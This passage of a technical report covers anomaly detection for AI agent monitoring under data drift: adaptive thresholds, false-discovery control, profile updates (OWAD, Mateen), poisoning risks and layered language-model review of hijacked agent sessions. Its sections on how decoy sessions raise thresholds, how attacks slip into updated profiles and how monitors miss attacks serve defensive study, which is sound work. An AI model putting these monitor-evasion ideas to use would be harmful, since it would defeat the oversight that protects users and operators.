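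The result holds if the starting threshold is within these limits, the scores have finite upper and lower bounds, and the threshold is updated after every session. The argument makes no assumption about probability, so the result holds even if an attacker chooses the scores.

With a step size of 10, the number of alarms in any run of sessions differs from the target by at most 110/10 = 11. A company that wants 10 alarms a day could get up to 21 on one day, but over 30 days it would get between 289 and 311. A step size of 1 widens the margin to 101 alarms, because the threshold takes longer to adjust after a change. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the highest recent score, and warn that very large steps make the threshold erratic.

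A step size that suits a target of 10% can fail badly at a very low target. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 for their quantile level. If the company used the same step with a target of 0.01%, a single alarm would push the level below zero, where the threshold is infinite. No session could then raise an alarm for about 9,800 sessions, or more than two hours.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of how much share prices would move, aiming for a miss rate of 10%, meaning that the actual movement would fall outside the predicted range on 10% of days. They compared a fixed quantile level with one adjusted by feedback, using a rolling window of 1,250 trading days, about five years, for both. With the fixed level, the miss rate strayed far from 10%, for example for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With feedback, it varied no more than it would if each day had an independent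 10% chance of a miss. They displayed four shares on which the fixed level clearly failed, but feedback did well on all 12 that they examined.

The guarantee applies to the long run, and the error rate can be much higher over short periods. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted 20% of outcomes to fall outside the predicted ranges. In one bad ten-week stretch, the original forecasts missed eight times. Their full controller, which also used the sum of past errors and predicted the next scores from other states' data, missed three times. Predicting scores is most useful when changes repeat, such as tax season at the office-assistant company.

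### Attacks also raise the threshold

The feedback rule guarantees that the share of sessions raising alarms approaches α. It does not control the FPR, because without labels it cannot distinguish false alarms from true ones. The rolling quantile has the same limitation when its window holds unlabelled sessions.

Suppose the company aims for 100 alarms a day, about what three reviewers can check, and a criminal group begins to hijack 1,000 sessions a day. Under the feedback rule, the company still gets about 100 alarms a day in the long run, so it can catch at most a tenth of the hijackings. A fixed threshold that caught 80% of them would produce 800 extra alarms a day. The reviewers couldn't check them all, but the company would notice the increase.

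An attacker could exploit the rule by using decoy sessions to raise the threshold. With a step size of 10 and a target of 0.01%, four decoys that each raise an alarm lift the threshold from 60 to almost 100. The threshold then takes about 40,000 sessions, or nearly ten hours, to return to 60.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that the mechanism holding the alarm rate on target also adapts to slow change, whatever the cause. The sum used to prove the alarm-rate guarantee is the same whether scores rise because of a harmless update or a fault, so a steady alarm rate is not evidence that the detector still works.

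An experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows how an adaptive threshold can hide a harmful change in the data. The experiment used a system that answers multiple-choice questions with a set of possible answers, and a miss occurs when the set omits the right one. The change roughly quadrupled the miss rate of a fixed threshold, but the adaptive threshold's miss rate stayed close to its 10% target. An operator who watched only the adaptive threshold's miss rate would have noticed almost nothing. A separate alarm, which tested whether the fixed threshold still worked, detected the change in every run on both subjects where the change was harmful.

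The company can similarly record the threshold as well as the alarms. If the threshold climbs from 60 to 85 in a day, someone should find out why, even if reviewers received the usual number of alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when a test detects an abrupt change, operators may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them.

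If reviewers correctly labelled every alarm as real or false, the company could raise the threshold only after false alarms, and a wave of attacks would no longer push it up. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses labels to limit misses, the novel inputs that a detector accepts as normal. (It calls the share of novel inputs that are missed the false-positive rate, the reverse of the usage here.) In its method, people label every flagged input and a small random sample of the rest.

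This works much less well when attacks are rare. If the company's detector misses two hijackings a day and reviewers check a random 1% of unflagged sessions, they will do about 1,000 extra reviews a day and find, on average, one missed hijacking every 50 days. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), uses the labels to update the scores as well as the threshold. It assumes that the labels are correct, and its guarantee applies only while the data are stationary.

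### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

Reviewers may care less about the FPR than about how many of their alarms are worth opening. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms, and is roughly one minus the precision. At an FPR of 1% and a recall of 80%, the company's FDR is about 99%. A rule that limits the FDR to 10% has to be much stricter when attacks are rare, because when there are few true alarms, even a few false ones can exceed the limit.

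The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets the threshold for a batch of m p-values, aiming to keep the false discovery rate (FDR) within a chosen limit. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the limit, then flags the k smallest. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, applied it to the standard Shuttle test dataset with 1,000 calibration observations and a limit of 20%. The FDR was 18% and recall was 99%.

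Rare anomalies can make such results impossible even for a perfect detector. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) considers 1,000 new observations, 1,000 calibration scores and a limit of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the procedure can flag observations only if at least ten have very small p-values. If every anomaly scores above every normal observation, the procedure finds all of them when there are ten, but only 3.1% on average when there are five. For ten hijackings among 100,000 sessions to be enough on their own, the company would need 99,999 calibration scores, about a full day of sessions that it knows to be benign.

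Sessions arrive one at a time, however, and the company may not want to wait for a batch. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, build on a method called LORD, which tests each session's p-value against its own level a(t). The levels must satisfy:

a(1) + a(2) + … + a(t) ≤ F × (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none)

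F is the FDR limit. A benign session tested at level a raises an alarm with probability at most a, so the sum on the left is an upper estimate of the number of false alarms. The limit on this sum is still F after the first alarm, and each later alarm raises it by another F. One way to stay within the limit is:

a(t) = W × [g(t) − g(t − r₁)] + F × [g(t − r₁) + g(t − r₂) + …]

W is a starting budget smaller than F, and r₁, r₂, … are the alarm times. The weights g(1), g(2), … decrease and add up to 1, and g is zero for alarms that have not yet happened. Suppose F is 10%, W is 5%, and the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛, …. The first three levels are 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. If the third session raises an alarm, the fourth level rises to 2.8%; otherwise, it falls to 0.3%.

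Practical weights shrink more slowly, but without alarms the levels still approach zero, and eventually even an obvious attack goes undetected. Statisticians call this alpha-death. To prevent it, Rebjock and colleagues give each past alarm and test less weight over time, multiplying its weight by δ at every step. Adding a small constant c to the discounted number of alarms means the level never has to fall below F × c × (1 − δ).

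In simulations with a limit of 10% and a δ of 0.99, the standard methods found almost nothing once anomalies were very rare. The new versions kept finding them, but their overall precision fell. With c = 0.1, for example, the minimum level is 0.01%, which by itself gives the company about ten false positives a day, as many as there are hijackings. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the discounted FDR, in which an alarm loses half its weight within 69 sessions.

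Rebjock and colleagues found that their rules gave much the same trade-off between precision and recall as fixed thresholds, but let operators choose a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) beforehand without labelled data. In *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025), an adaptive rule for sensor data kept to the FDR limit where a fixed threshold exceeded it, particularly when anomalies were rare, but the fixed threshold could detect more anomalies.

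FDR control also depends on valid p-values. After the rise of one standard deviation, 9.2% of benign sessions have p-values of 1% or less, so LORD underestimates its false alarms. The company would have to recalibrate its p-values before it could rely on the limit. The standard proof also requires each benign p-value to be independent of all the others, and Rebjock and colleagues extend their method only to dependence between nearby observations.

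### The ranking stays the same

Recalibration can fully correct for some shifts. If a new language model raises the scores of benign and hijacked sessions equally, raising the threshold by the same amount restores both the FPR and recall. In an earlier example, all scores fell by one standard deviation and recall dropped from 80% to 44%. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would restore the original recall.

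The result is different if only the benign scores rise. Suppose they rise by one while the attack scores keep their mean of 3.168. Raising the threshold to 3.326 returns the FPR to 1% but lowers recall to 44%. Recall stays at 80% if the threshold is left where it was, but the detector then produces 9,240 false positives a day. No threshold restores both original rates, because more benign sessions now score as high as the attacks.

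A moving threshold can improve comparisons between scores from different times. If all scores are higher on Mondays, a threshold that rises on Mondays has the same effect as subtracting the Monday average from each score. But it does not change the ranking of sessions judged against the same threshold, so a hijacked session that scores lower than a benign one still cannot be flagged without also flagging the benign one.

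*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found this limit in network data. Its detector returns a set of possible labels for each piece of traffic. Calibrating on traffic altered in the same way as the test traffic restored the intended probability that the set contains the true label. On one dataset, the model ranked the true label near the top and the sets usually held about one label. On two others, it often ranked the true label lower, so the sets had to be larger to include it. Abbasi and colleagues saw the same problem in hijacked agents, where moving the threshold restored the number of alarms but left the sequence network catching few attacks.

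Recalibration can still be worthwhile for agents. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different roles in an agent's tool calls. When the detector's scores became very noisy, recalibrating online led to about half as many violations as keeping each role's threshold fixed. Because recalibration also reduces usefulness, the paper recommends measuring how far the data have shifted and recalibrating only when the risk under the old threshold is about to exceed its limit.

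## Updating the normal profile and choosing what it learns from

Some shifts require a model update, which trains the detector on newer data and changes its profile of normal behaviour. In an earlier example, a software update lowered one feature by 4, and every attack then scored below every benign session. Changing the threshold could not correct this, but moving the centre of the profile from 0 to −4 did.

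A company has to decide when to update the normal profile, which sessions to learn from and how much of the old profile to keep. If the office-assistant company waits too long, its reviewers spend weeks on false alarms. If it learns from the wrong sessions, it may teach the detector that an attack is normal. If it discards the old profile, next spring's tax records will raise alarms again. Stocco and Tonella add two requirements in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*: someone must test the new detector before it replaces the old one, and the switch must not interrupt the service.

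### How OWAD updates a detector

Han and colleagues built a framework called OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) for detectors trained only on normal data. It compares an old set of observations, which people have checked, with a new set that nobody has checked. Han and colleagues recommend making this comparison at regular intervals and also after suspicious events or system updates.

OWAD first calibrates the scores by replacing each one with the share of old observations that look less normal. A session that looks more normal than 80% of the old ones receives 0.8. The result is nearly a conformal p-value, except that OWAD fits a rising line through the values. The calibrated scores of the old observations are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the new observations should be too if the profile still fits.

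The second step tests for a shift. OWAD divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and calculates the share of each set that falls in each bin. It measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/Q₂) + …

P₁ and Q₁ are the two sets' shares in the first bin, and so on. The result is zero when the shares are identical. OWAD then shuffles the observations between the sets many times, and reports a shift if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the one between the original sets.

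In the third step, OWAD selects which new observations people should label, since the detector cannot distinguish a harmless change from an attack that looks the same. OWAD searches for a mixture of old and new observations that reproduces the new distribution, keeping as many old ones and adding as few new ones as possible. Suppose there are 1,000 observations in each set, and 10% of the old ones but 25% of the new ones fall in the lowest bin. Keeping all the old observations and adding 200 of the 250 new ones from that bin gives 300 out of 1,200, which is 25%. Analysts then check 200 observations instead of 1,000 and discard any attacks they find.

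OWAD finds the mixture by giving every observation a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusting the weights. It minimises a loss with one term for the mismatch between the distributions, one for the labelling work and one that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. OWAD also adds to the mixture every new observation whose score lies outside the old range.

Finally, OWAD trains the model on the chosen observations. Training on a small new set alone can erase what a neural network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, OWAD adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

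penalty = c × [Ω₁(θ₁* − θ₁)² + Ω₂(θ₂* − θ₂)² + …]

Here θ₁ is a parameter's old value, θ₁* is its new value, c sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω₁ measures how strongly the parameter affects the model's output on old observations. Changing a parameter by 0.2 adds 0.4c to the loss if its Ω is 10, but only 0.004c if its Ω is 0.1. Old observations that OWAD left out of the mixture contribute little to Ω, so the model can forget outdated behaviour more easily than behaviour that is still normal.

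### Results on logs and a power grid

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on 214 days of logs from a BlueGene/L supercomputer, with DeepLog as the detector. They updated each model once, in the first test period, with labels for at most 30% of the data set aside for updating. These are the results two periods later, without further updates:

| Method | False positives | Missed anomalies | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
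| No update | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 6,213 | 28 | 0.43 |
| UNLEARN | 7,369 | 26 | 0.39 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 3,237 | 106 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 2,519 | 35 | 0.65 |

The earlier method UNLEARN also protects important parameters, while TRANSCENDENT selects new observations that fit the old data poorly. OWAD removed 62% of the false positives while missing about as many anomalies as before. The F1 scores imply that the detector caught roughly 2,400 anomalies both with OWAD and without an update, so precision rose from about 27% to 48%, which means more than half of the alarms were still false.

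Plain retraining hardly helped, despite having the same labelling budget. One reason is that it used its labels on observations near the alarm threshold, which give little information about the rest of the new distribution. In a separate comparison, retraining on observations chosen by OWAD gave an F1 score of 0.50 in the third period, compared with 0.40 when retraining used its own selection. Adding OWAD's parameter penalty, which preserves old knowledge, raised the score from 0.50 to 0.65.

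Timing also mattered. When Han and colleagues postponed the OWAD update to the second period, the F1 score in the third fell below 0.45. They suggest the shift had grown by then and was harder to correct.

They also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from more than 20 devices at a Chinese electricity company, and reported false positives for three of them:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
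|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed gradually. Device C had restarted after a system update, and its services then ran in a different order. OWAD detected no shift on device A, although false positives there rose more than fivefold. A change in only the most extreme scores can multiply false positives while barely altering the overall distribution.

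Labelling was quick, with one operator taking about half an hour to check and explain some 200 log entries. But the trial did not measure recall, because nobody knew which anomalies had really occurred. Counting false positives alone can't show whether a detector catches anomalies, since one that accepted everything would have no false positives.

### Keeping a long memory and a short one

OWAD discards old observations to make room for new ones. Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024) argue in *Mateen* that this can throw away knowledge that is still useful. Their system, Mateen, keeps several autoencoders trained on different past data.

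Mateen collects network traffic in batches of 50,000 observations and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each batch's reconstruction errors with those of recent benign data. If the two sets of errors differ, it chooses 1% of the batch for people to label. To cover the whole distribution, it sorts the batch by reconstruction error, cuts it into small groups and takes some observations from each. Within a group, it favours observations that resemble many others and observations that are unlike the rest.

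If the current model's F1 score on the labelled sample is above 99%, Mateen does not update its models. Otherwise, it removes the attacks from the sample and retrains a long-lived model on all the benign data collected so far, including the new sample. It also trains a temporary copy of that model on only the new benign sample. The model with the best F1 score on the labelled sample then handles the next batch. When Mateen has too many models, it merges the better temporary ones by averaging their parameters and deletes the worst.

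Alotaibi and Maffeis compared Mateen with OWAD, giving each 500 labels for every shifted batch. These are the accuracies:

| Change in benign traffic | No update | OWAD | Mateen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, small network (IDS17) | 83.5% | 78.0% | 89.7% |
| Gradual, larger network (IDS18) | 90.8% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Abrupt (Kitsune) | 27.9% | 84.9% | 95.2% |
| Brief, recurring (Kitsune, rearranged) | 80.6% | 86.8% | 91.9% |

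OWAD did worse than not updating at all on both collections with gradual change, probably because it discarded observations that still described normal traffic. It helped greatly when the change was abrupt. However, the Kitsune collection exaggerates abrupt change because each file comes from a different environment, so testing on one file after another is more like moving the detector to a new network than like adding a calendar tool.

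An experiment that tested parts of Mateen separately shows why it is hard to decide in advance how much past data to keep. On IDS17, where the change is gradual, the long-lived model alone had an F1 score of 92.7%, slightly above the full system's 92.2%. On a version of Kitsune with a constant share of attacks, the long-lived model scored 24.0% and the full system 95.9%, because a few hundred new observations barely affected a model trained on hundreds of thousands of old ones. The temporary models alone scored about 80% or less on both datasets, since each learned from too little data.

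Mateen needs a steady supply of labels. In one experiment, people had to label 0.5% of each shifted batch, or 250 observations. The shift test flagged all 29 batches of IDS17, so it saved no work and people had to label 7,250 observations. With batches this large, the test reacts to differences too small to matter. At the office-assistant company, labelling 1% of all sessions would mean 1,000 reviews a day, enough work for about 31 people.

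Mateen still beat OWAD and the unchanged model when labels were late or partly wrong. It did so when ten more batches arrived during each update, which would take five days at the company, and when Alotaibi and Maffeis reversed up to half of the labels at random. Real mistakes may be less random, though. Reviewers are most likely to mislabel the attacks that look most like ordinary work, which the profile must not learn.

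Attacks may also be too rare to appear in the sample. A batch of 50,000 sessions at the company contains about five hijackings, so a random 1% sample would include one only about once in 20 batches. Mateen's preference for unusual observations might raise that rate. But when a sample contains no hijackings, the company cannot use it to tell which model detects them. The company would in effect be choosing the model with the fewest false alarms, which could be the least sensitive one.

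### Replacing people's labels

In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) avoid manual labelling after deployment by using pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses treated as true. Their detector is a classifier, and its initial training still needs labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks.

An autoencoder first learns to represent normal observations as similar to one another and unlike attacks. The method then measures how similar each training observation is to the average normal one. It fits one bell curve to the similarities of normal traffic and another to those of attacks, and labels a new observation as normal or an attack according to which curve makes its similarity more probable. The encoder and decoder each produce a pair of curves, and the method uses the pair whose curves are further apart.

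Once it has pseudo-labels, the method selects observations much as OWAD does and updates a copy of the model, keeping the original frozen as a "teacher". To limit forgetting, training penalises the copy if pairs of observations that were similar for the teacher are no longer similar for the copy. In tests on network traffic, the method's F1 score was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's.

The method's weak point is its assumption that curves fitted to old data can label new data correctly. Suppose the similarity of normal sessions averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that of known attacks averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a new backup tool produces sessions with a similarity of 0.6, the method labels them as attacks, and the update can push them further from normal. It labels an unseen attack with a similarity of 0.88 as normal, and the model may learn to treat it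 as normal. Alotaibi and Maffeis warn that estimated labels can cause this kind of self-poisoning.

The evidence is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. In one of the two tests, Mousavipour and colleagues trained on traffic from 2017 and adapted to traffic from 2019. The 2019 data had few benign observations, so they added synthetic ones, which made up about 98% of the benign data for that year. Synthetic data can reproduce the variety in the real examples but cannot add normal behaviour that those examples lack.

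Stocco and Tonella use a different substitute for labels, the performance of the monitored system. They tested this on a simulated self-driving car, using an autoencoder to flag unfamiliar road scenes. If the autoencoder raises an alarm but the car stays near the centre of its lane, or its driving network remains confident, their framework treats the alarm as probably false and saves the scene for retraining. This greatly reduced false positives without reducing detection of real trouble.

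It suits a monitor meant to predict bad driving, because good driving is direct evidence that nothing is wrong. An AI agent's success at the user's task is much weaker evidence of this. In the running example, the hijacked assistant returned a correct list of unpaid invoices after sending away the contact file.

### Updating only after a shift

Frequent updates are a burden for small devices, such as sensors that communicate by radio. In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution*, Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a small model on the device and do the training on a server. The device sends the server the observations it rates most likely to be anomalous. The server trains on these and a stored selection of earlier observations, a technique called experience replay. It sends the device a new model only when two consecutive batches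 differ significantly.

Marinova and colleagues tested this on photographs, treating cats as the anomalies and simulating shifts with noise, fog, frost and changes in brightness. The 755 batches contained 54 shifts. The server detected 39 of them and raised 35 false alarms, so it sent 74 updates, fewer than a tenth as many as updating after every batch would have required. Anomaly detection was nearly as good as with constant updating. Sending the same number of updates at random times worked less well, which is good evidence that timing matters as well as frequency.

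The method reduces how many models are transmitted, but not how many labels are needed. Marinova and colleagues assume that accurate labels reach the server in time for training, either from people or from an independent process that later reveals the truth. The device sent at least 15 of the 64 images in each batch, so nearly a quarter of all observations needed a label. At the office-assistant company, the same share would be more than 23,000 sessions a day.

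The test also used only abrupt changes, and the server compared each batch only with the one before it. If benign activity changed slightly every day, consecutive batches might never differ enough to trigger an update, even after the profile had become badly outdated.

### How quickly the profile should follow a drift

Slow, steady change calls for small, regular updates. Suppose the normal profile is a single average, which the company updates once a day:

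new centre = (1 − λ) × old centre + λ × today's benign average

The rate λ is between 0 and 1. A rate of 0.05 gives today's data a weight of 5%, much like averaging over the last 20 days.

Now suppose the benign average rises by d each day, and let G be the gap between that average and the centre just before an update. The update closes a fraction λ of the gap and leaves (1 − λ)G. By the next day, the average has risen by another d. Once the gap has settled at a constant size:

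G = (1 − λ)G + d, so G = d/λ

The profile therefore always trails a steady drift. The size of the gap determines the FPR if the anomaly score is the distance above the centre and the threshold stays at 2.326 standard deviations. These are the results for a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a day:

| Rate λ | Gap, in standard deviations | FPR | False positives a day | Days to close half of a sudden change |
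|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 1,300 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 1,700 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.2% | 9,200 | 69 |

Without any updates, the gap would reach 3.65 standard deviations after a year, and about 91% of benign sessions would raise an alarm. Even the slowest rate in the table is far better. After a sudden change, though, a rate of 0.01 leaves reviewers with extra false positives for months, so an update triggered by a detected shift can be useful alongside the regular ones.

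A very high rate also causes problems. With λ at 0.5, three-quarters of Monday morning's profile would come from Saturday and Sunday, when people use the assistant differently. If each kind of task had its own profile, a high rate would also make the centres jump around by chance, because averages over small groups are noisy.

Fast updating also gives more weight to any hostile sessions in the recent data, so the profile may come to treat them as normal.

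### Cleaning the data before training

The simplest precaution is to learn only from sessions that raised no alarm. This excludes attacks the detector already recognises, but it also excludes any harmless change large enough to cross the threshold, as does SPOT's rule of ignoring flagged scores.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) describes a more flexible method. The system divides recent web traffic into consecutive periods and trains a small model on each, so an attack that lasts an hour affects only one or two models. All the models then vote on every packet in the training data, with more weight given to those trained on more packets. The system removes packets that too many models label abnormal and trains the final detector on the rest.

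The system chooses its settings automatically. A period ends when the rate of new content levels off, which took a little over two hours on average for the two university servers in the study. To set the voting threshold V, the system takes the packets that at least one model rejected, calculates the share p(V) that a threshold of V would let through, and chooses the V that maximizes p(V) − V. This balances keeping more of the disputed packets against keeping the threshold strict. If no value of V stands out, the models cannot separate normal from abnormal traffic well, and the operators should be told.

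A detector trained on the raw traffic found none of the attacks in the test, presumably because similar attacks in that traffic had become part of its profile. After fully automatic cleaning of the training data, detectors found 92.9% of the attacks on one server and all of them on the other, with FPRs of 0.16% and 0.10%. The attacks were all of one class, aimed at forum software, so these figures are weak evidence of recall for other attacks.

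The system keeps the detector current by adding a new small model at the end of each period and dropping the oldest. A detector that was never updated raised alarms on about 7% of packets in traffic collected months later from one server. The updated detector's alarm rate also rose at first, but it fell below 1% once the detector had adapted. Updating helped little over an ordinary 500-hour stretch, and on the other server it doubled the false-positive rate from 0.13% to 0.26%.

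The method relies on attacks affecting only a minority of the periods. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish legitimate change from an attack that lasts long enough to affect most of the models. For the same reason, harmless new behaviour is excluded from the profile until most of the models have been trained on it. Suppose the office-assistant company trained one model a day, kept the latest 25, and removed any session that more than half of them rejected. A backup tool introduced today would enter the profile only after 13 models had been trained on its activity, almost two weeks later.

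Robust statistics reduce the influence of hostile data that get through. One extreme value can move an average a long way but hardly affects the median. If 5% of the update data are hostile, they can raise the median no further than the 52.6th percentile of the benign data (0.5/0.95). On a bell curve, that is 0.07 standard deviations above the true median, however extreme the hostile values are. The median responds just as little to a new but harmless kind of session that makes up 5% of the data, so those sessions may keep causing false positives.

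### When an attacker's influence has a limit

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove how far hostile data can move a profile under certain conditions. They study a detector that accepts any observation within a fixed radius of a centre and updates the centre as a moving average. Their main result assumes the following:

- Attackers supply at most a share ν of the data on average.
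- Benign observations are independent draws from a single distribution, symmetric around a mean that never changes, and all of them lie within the radius at the start.
- The detector learns only from observations it accepts.
- If the FPR exceeds a limit α, operators switch off updating and reload a safe earlier profile.

The expected movement of the centre in any chosen direction, measured in radii, is then at most:

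[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

When α is zero, this limit reduces to ν/(1 − ν), the distance at which the strongest push from hostile data equals the pull from benign data. An accepted observation lies at most one radius from the current centre, so hostile data can push the centre with a strength of at most ν. Benign data pull it back towards their own mean with a strength of 1 − ν times the distance it has moved.

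If attackers supply 5% of the data, the centre moves by at most 5.3% of the radius on average, or 6.3% if α is 1%. This limit holds however long the attack continues. If the attackers' share is not capped, there is no such limit for a profile that discards old data. A profile that keeps all past data is much harder to move, but it becomes equally slow to follow legitimate changes.

A company can only approximate these conditions. It does not know what share of its data is hostile, although it can limit how many sessions from any one customer or outside source enter an update. It also needs labels to measure the FPR. The most serious obstacle is the assumption that the benign mean is fixed, since a company updates its profile because normal behaviour changes. A new calendar tool could push the FPR above α without any attack, and reloading the earlier profile would then bring back the false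 positives that the update was meant to remove.

### Limits and approval for larger changes

When benign activity changes, the company can limit how far the profile follows it each day without supervision. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the profile's centre may move by at most 0.02 standard deviations a day. The steady drift in the table requires only 0.01 a day, so the limit does not affect it. After a sudden change of one standard deviation, the centre takes 25 days instead of 14 to close half the gap, which gives investigators more time to find out what happened.

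Small changes can accumulate even with a daily limit, since steps of 0.02 standard deviations a day can add up to 0.6 in 30 days. To catch this, the company can keep a frozen copy of a profile it has checked and measure how far the current profile has moved from it. If the difference exceeds, say, 0.5 standard deviations, automatic updating stops until someone reviews the change. A steady, harmless drift of 0.01 a day would also trigger this review after about 50 days. The company should not use the frozen copy to flag individual sessions, because it would soon produce the same false positives as a detector that never changed.

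A waiting period can also help, since investigators may discover an attack before its sessions enter the profile. But waiting k days widens the gap by another kd. With a drift of 0.01 a day and λ at 0.05, a delay of two weeks increases the gap from 0.2 to 0.34 and the FPR from 1.7% to 2.4%.

The person who approves a larger update needs to know what the detector would newly accept. OWAD's selection helps by giving analysts examples of behaviour that has become common and behaviour that has disappeared. They can compare these with the deployment log and ask the users concerned about them. The company should also run the new detector on recent benign sessions and stored attacks before it replaces the old one, as Stocco and Tonella recommend. This test can show whether the update makes the detector miss known attacks, but it provides little evidence about kinds of attack nobody has recorded.

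Approval lets the company treat two equally large changes differently. If the deployment log explains a change and a sample of the sessions looks harmless, the company can let the profile adapt that day. If nobody can explain the change, it is safer to leave the profile unchanged and accept the extra alarms while someone investigates.

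## How alarms are filtered and reviewed in live monitoring

Extra alarms are acceptable only while reviewers have time to check them. A company can save them time with layered monitoring, which puts a second automatic check between the detector and the people. A detector that uses little compute scores every session. A slower test that uses more compute, often a language model that reads the whole trace, then checks the flagged sessions. People review whatever still looks suspicious, and their verdicts help the company recalibrate the threshold and choose sessions for the next model update.

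The second stage may also narrow the semantic gap, because a language model can read the company's rules and, where confidentiality allows, the user's request. If it can identify which unusual sessions are legitimate, rare but harmless sessions would set off the detector without reaching the reviewers. Premise 5 may then hold even when premise 3 fails.

### How the errors of two stages combine

Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and FPR of the detector. Let R₂ be the share of flagged attacks that the second stage keeps, and F₂ the share of flagged benign sessions that it keeps. For the whole system:

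recall = R₁ × R₂

FPR = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the office-assistant company's detector has a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 5%, and its language model keeps 90% of the flagged attacks. The table shows a day's sessions for two values of F₂:

| | Hijacked sessions | Benign sessions, F₂ = 2% | Benign sessions, F₂ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
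| Kept by the language model | 8.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Recall is 0.81 in both cases. With an F₂ of 2%, precision is 7.5% and three reviewers could almost keep up. With an F₂ of 20%, precision is 0.8%, and the company is in the same position as it was with a single detector that had an FPR of 1%.

The same language model can have very different false-positive rates depending on which sessions it reviews. Suppose 5% of benign sessions resemble attacks, and the model wrongly flags 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. On a random sample of benign sessions, its false-positive rate would be 1.95%. But if the first-stage detector sends it exactly the benign sessions that resemble attacks, the model will wrongly flag 20% of them. A company therefore has to test the second stage on sessions that the first has flagged. It also helps if the two stages use different information, because they are then less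 likely to make the same mistakes.

Overall recall can't exceed the detector's recall. A perfect language model would remove every false positive, but it would still miss any hijacked session that the detector didn't flag. This is a reason to set the detector's threshold low. If a lower threshold raised the detector's recall to 0.95 and its FPR to 10%, overall recall could rise to about 0.86, but the language model would have to read about 10,000 sessions a day instead of 5,000.

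### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google had a commercial system of this kind for AI agents in private preview. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second examines these sessions and explains its verdict in ordinary language. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The system looks for misused tools, abused permissions, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources.

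Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, adds that the second layer uses a language model for reasoning. Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, and appears in the same console as a customer's other security alerts.

Pogorelec describes an agent that can list a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Nothing fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The user may be taking stock or copying the catalogue for a competitor, and a language model could tell which only if the trace contained evidence of the user's purpose.

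The system requires customers to record prompts and responses, so it has more of that evidence than a detector that receives only tool calls. It analyses sessions separately from the agents' work, which avoids slowing the agents, but an alarm can arrive after the harm has occurred.

Google Cloud's overview gives no recall or false-positive rate for any layer. A customer would have to measure both on its own sessions, and few customers have enough known attacks to measure recall. Google is also working on a feature that would let customers describe anomalies in their own words, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. Such a test could show how many false positives a new rule would have caused, but it would reveal little about missed attacks unless someone had already identified attacks in that traffic.

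### Auditing only selected actions

A language model can also check an action before the agent carries it out. This can prevent harm, but checking every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured what happens when a set of rules, called a gate, decides which actions the model checks. The experiment shows how a first stage affects the second, although the gate is not an anomaly detector.

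The gate's rules match either a single action, such as a particular shell command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses the agent's task and recent steps to classify the pending action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the whole run.

The gate began with a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. A language model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score on a set of 80 runs:

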